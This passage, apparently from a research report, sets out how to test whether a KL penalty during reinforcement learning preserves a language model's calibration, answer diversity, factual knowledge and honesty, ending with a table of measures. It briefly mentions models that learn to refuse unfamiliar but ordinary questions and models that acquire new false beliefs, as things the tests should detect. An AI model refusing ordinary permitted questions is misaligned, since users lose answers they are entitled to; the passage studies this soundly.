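A probe can mislead in the other direction by learning the facts from its own training data. Training it on one set of facts and testing it on another guards against this, and so does running the same procedure on a model that never saw the facts. Multiple-choice questions need a correction for guessing. With four options, a model that knew a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would score 40%.

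The facts should include some that the training prompts never mention, because the penalty does not directly cover those. The wrong answers should include false statements that the model made during training. Otherwise a rise in accuracy could hide new false beliefs, as it did in the RLVR runs described earlier.

### Honesty: compare models at the same willingness to answer

A model that declines some questions can seem more honest about its uncertainty when it is only more cautious. Suppose one model answers every question and is right 60% of the time, while another answers 60% of the questions and is right on 80% of those. To compare them at the same answer rate, one can rank the first model's answers by confidence and discard the lowest 40%. If 80% of the remaining answers are right, the two models are equally good at recognising what they don't know and differ only in how readily they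 answer.

Repeating this at every threshold gives a curve of accuracy against the share of questions attempted. If a model loses self-knowledge, its curve drops, but if it only answers more often, it moves along the same curve. The model's default position on the curve also matters because that is the behaviour users see. Researchers should draw one curve from the model's stated confidence and another from its probabilities, because training can damage one and leave the other intact.

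Tu and colleagues recommend that every study report the three measures in their comparison, described earlier. One of these, the count of unattempted questions, includes every response from which they could extract no answer, so a badly formatted or truncated reply could be counted as an abstention. Some of the large falls in abstention reported earlier may therefore reflect better formatting. To avoid this confusion, studies should count explicit refusals separately.

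The test should also include questions with no answer, to detect guessing, and ordinary questions from subjects outside the training data, to detect a model that has learned to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar.

### What would show protection

Every row below compares runs that use the KL penalty with early-stopped runs at β = 0, once at matched reward and once at matched drift. The penalty's advantage should be larger than the spread between seeds.

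| Property | Measure | Extra control | Result that would show protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Both parts of the Brier score, smooth calibration error, ECE | One fitted temperature per model | Lower calibration error with no loss of refinement, even after temperature scaling |
| Diversity | Distinct valid answers, and the chance that two valid answers differ | Several sampling temperatures | More variety among valid answers, with as many of them valid |
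| Knowledge | Plain questions, prompts with examples, and probes on the same facts | Facts missing from the training prompts | Fewer facts lost in all three tests, and fewer new falsehoods |
| Honesty | Accuracy against share attempted | Unanswerable questions, with format failures counted separately | Higher accuracy at the same share attempted |
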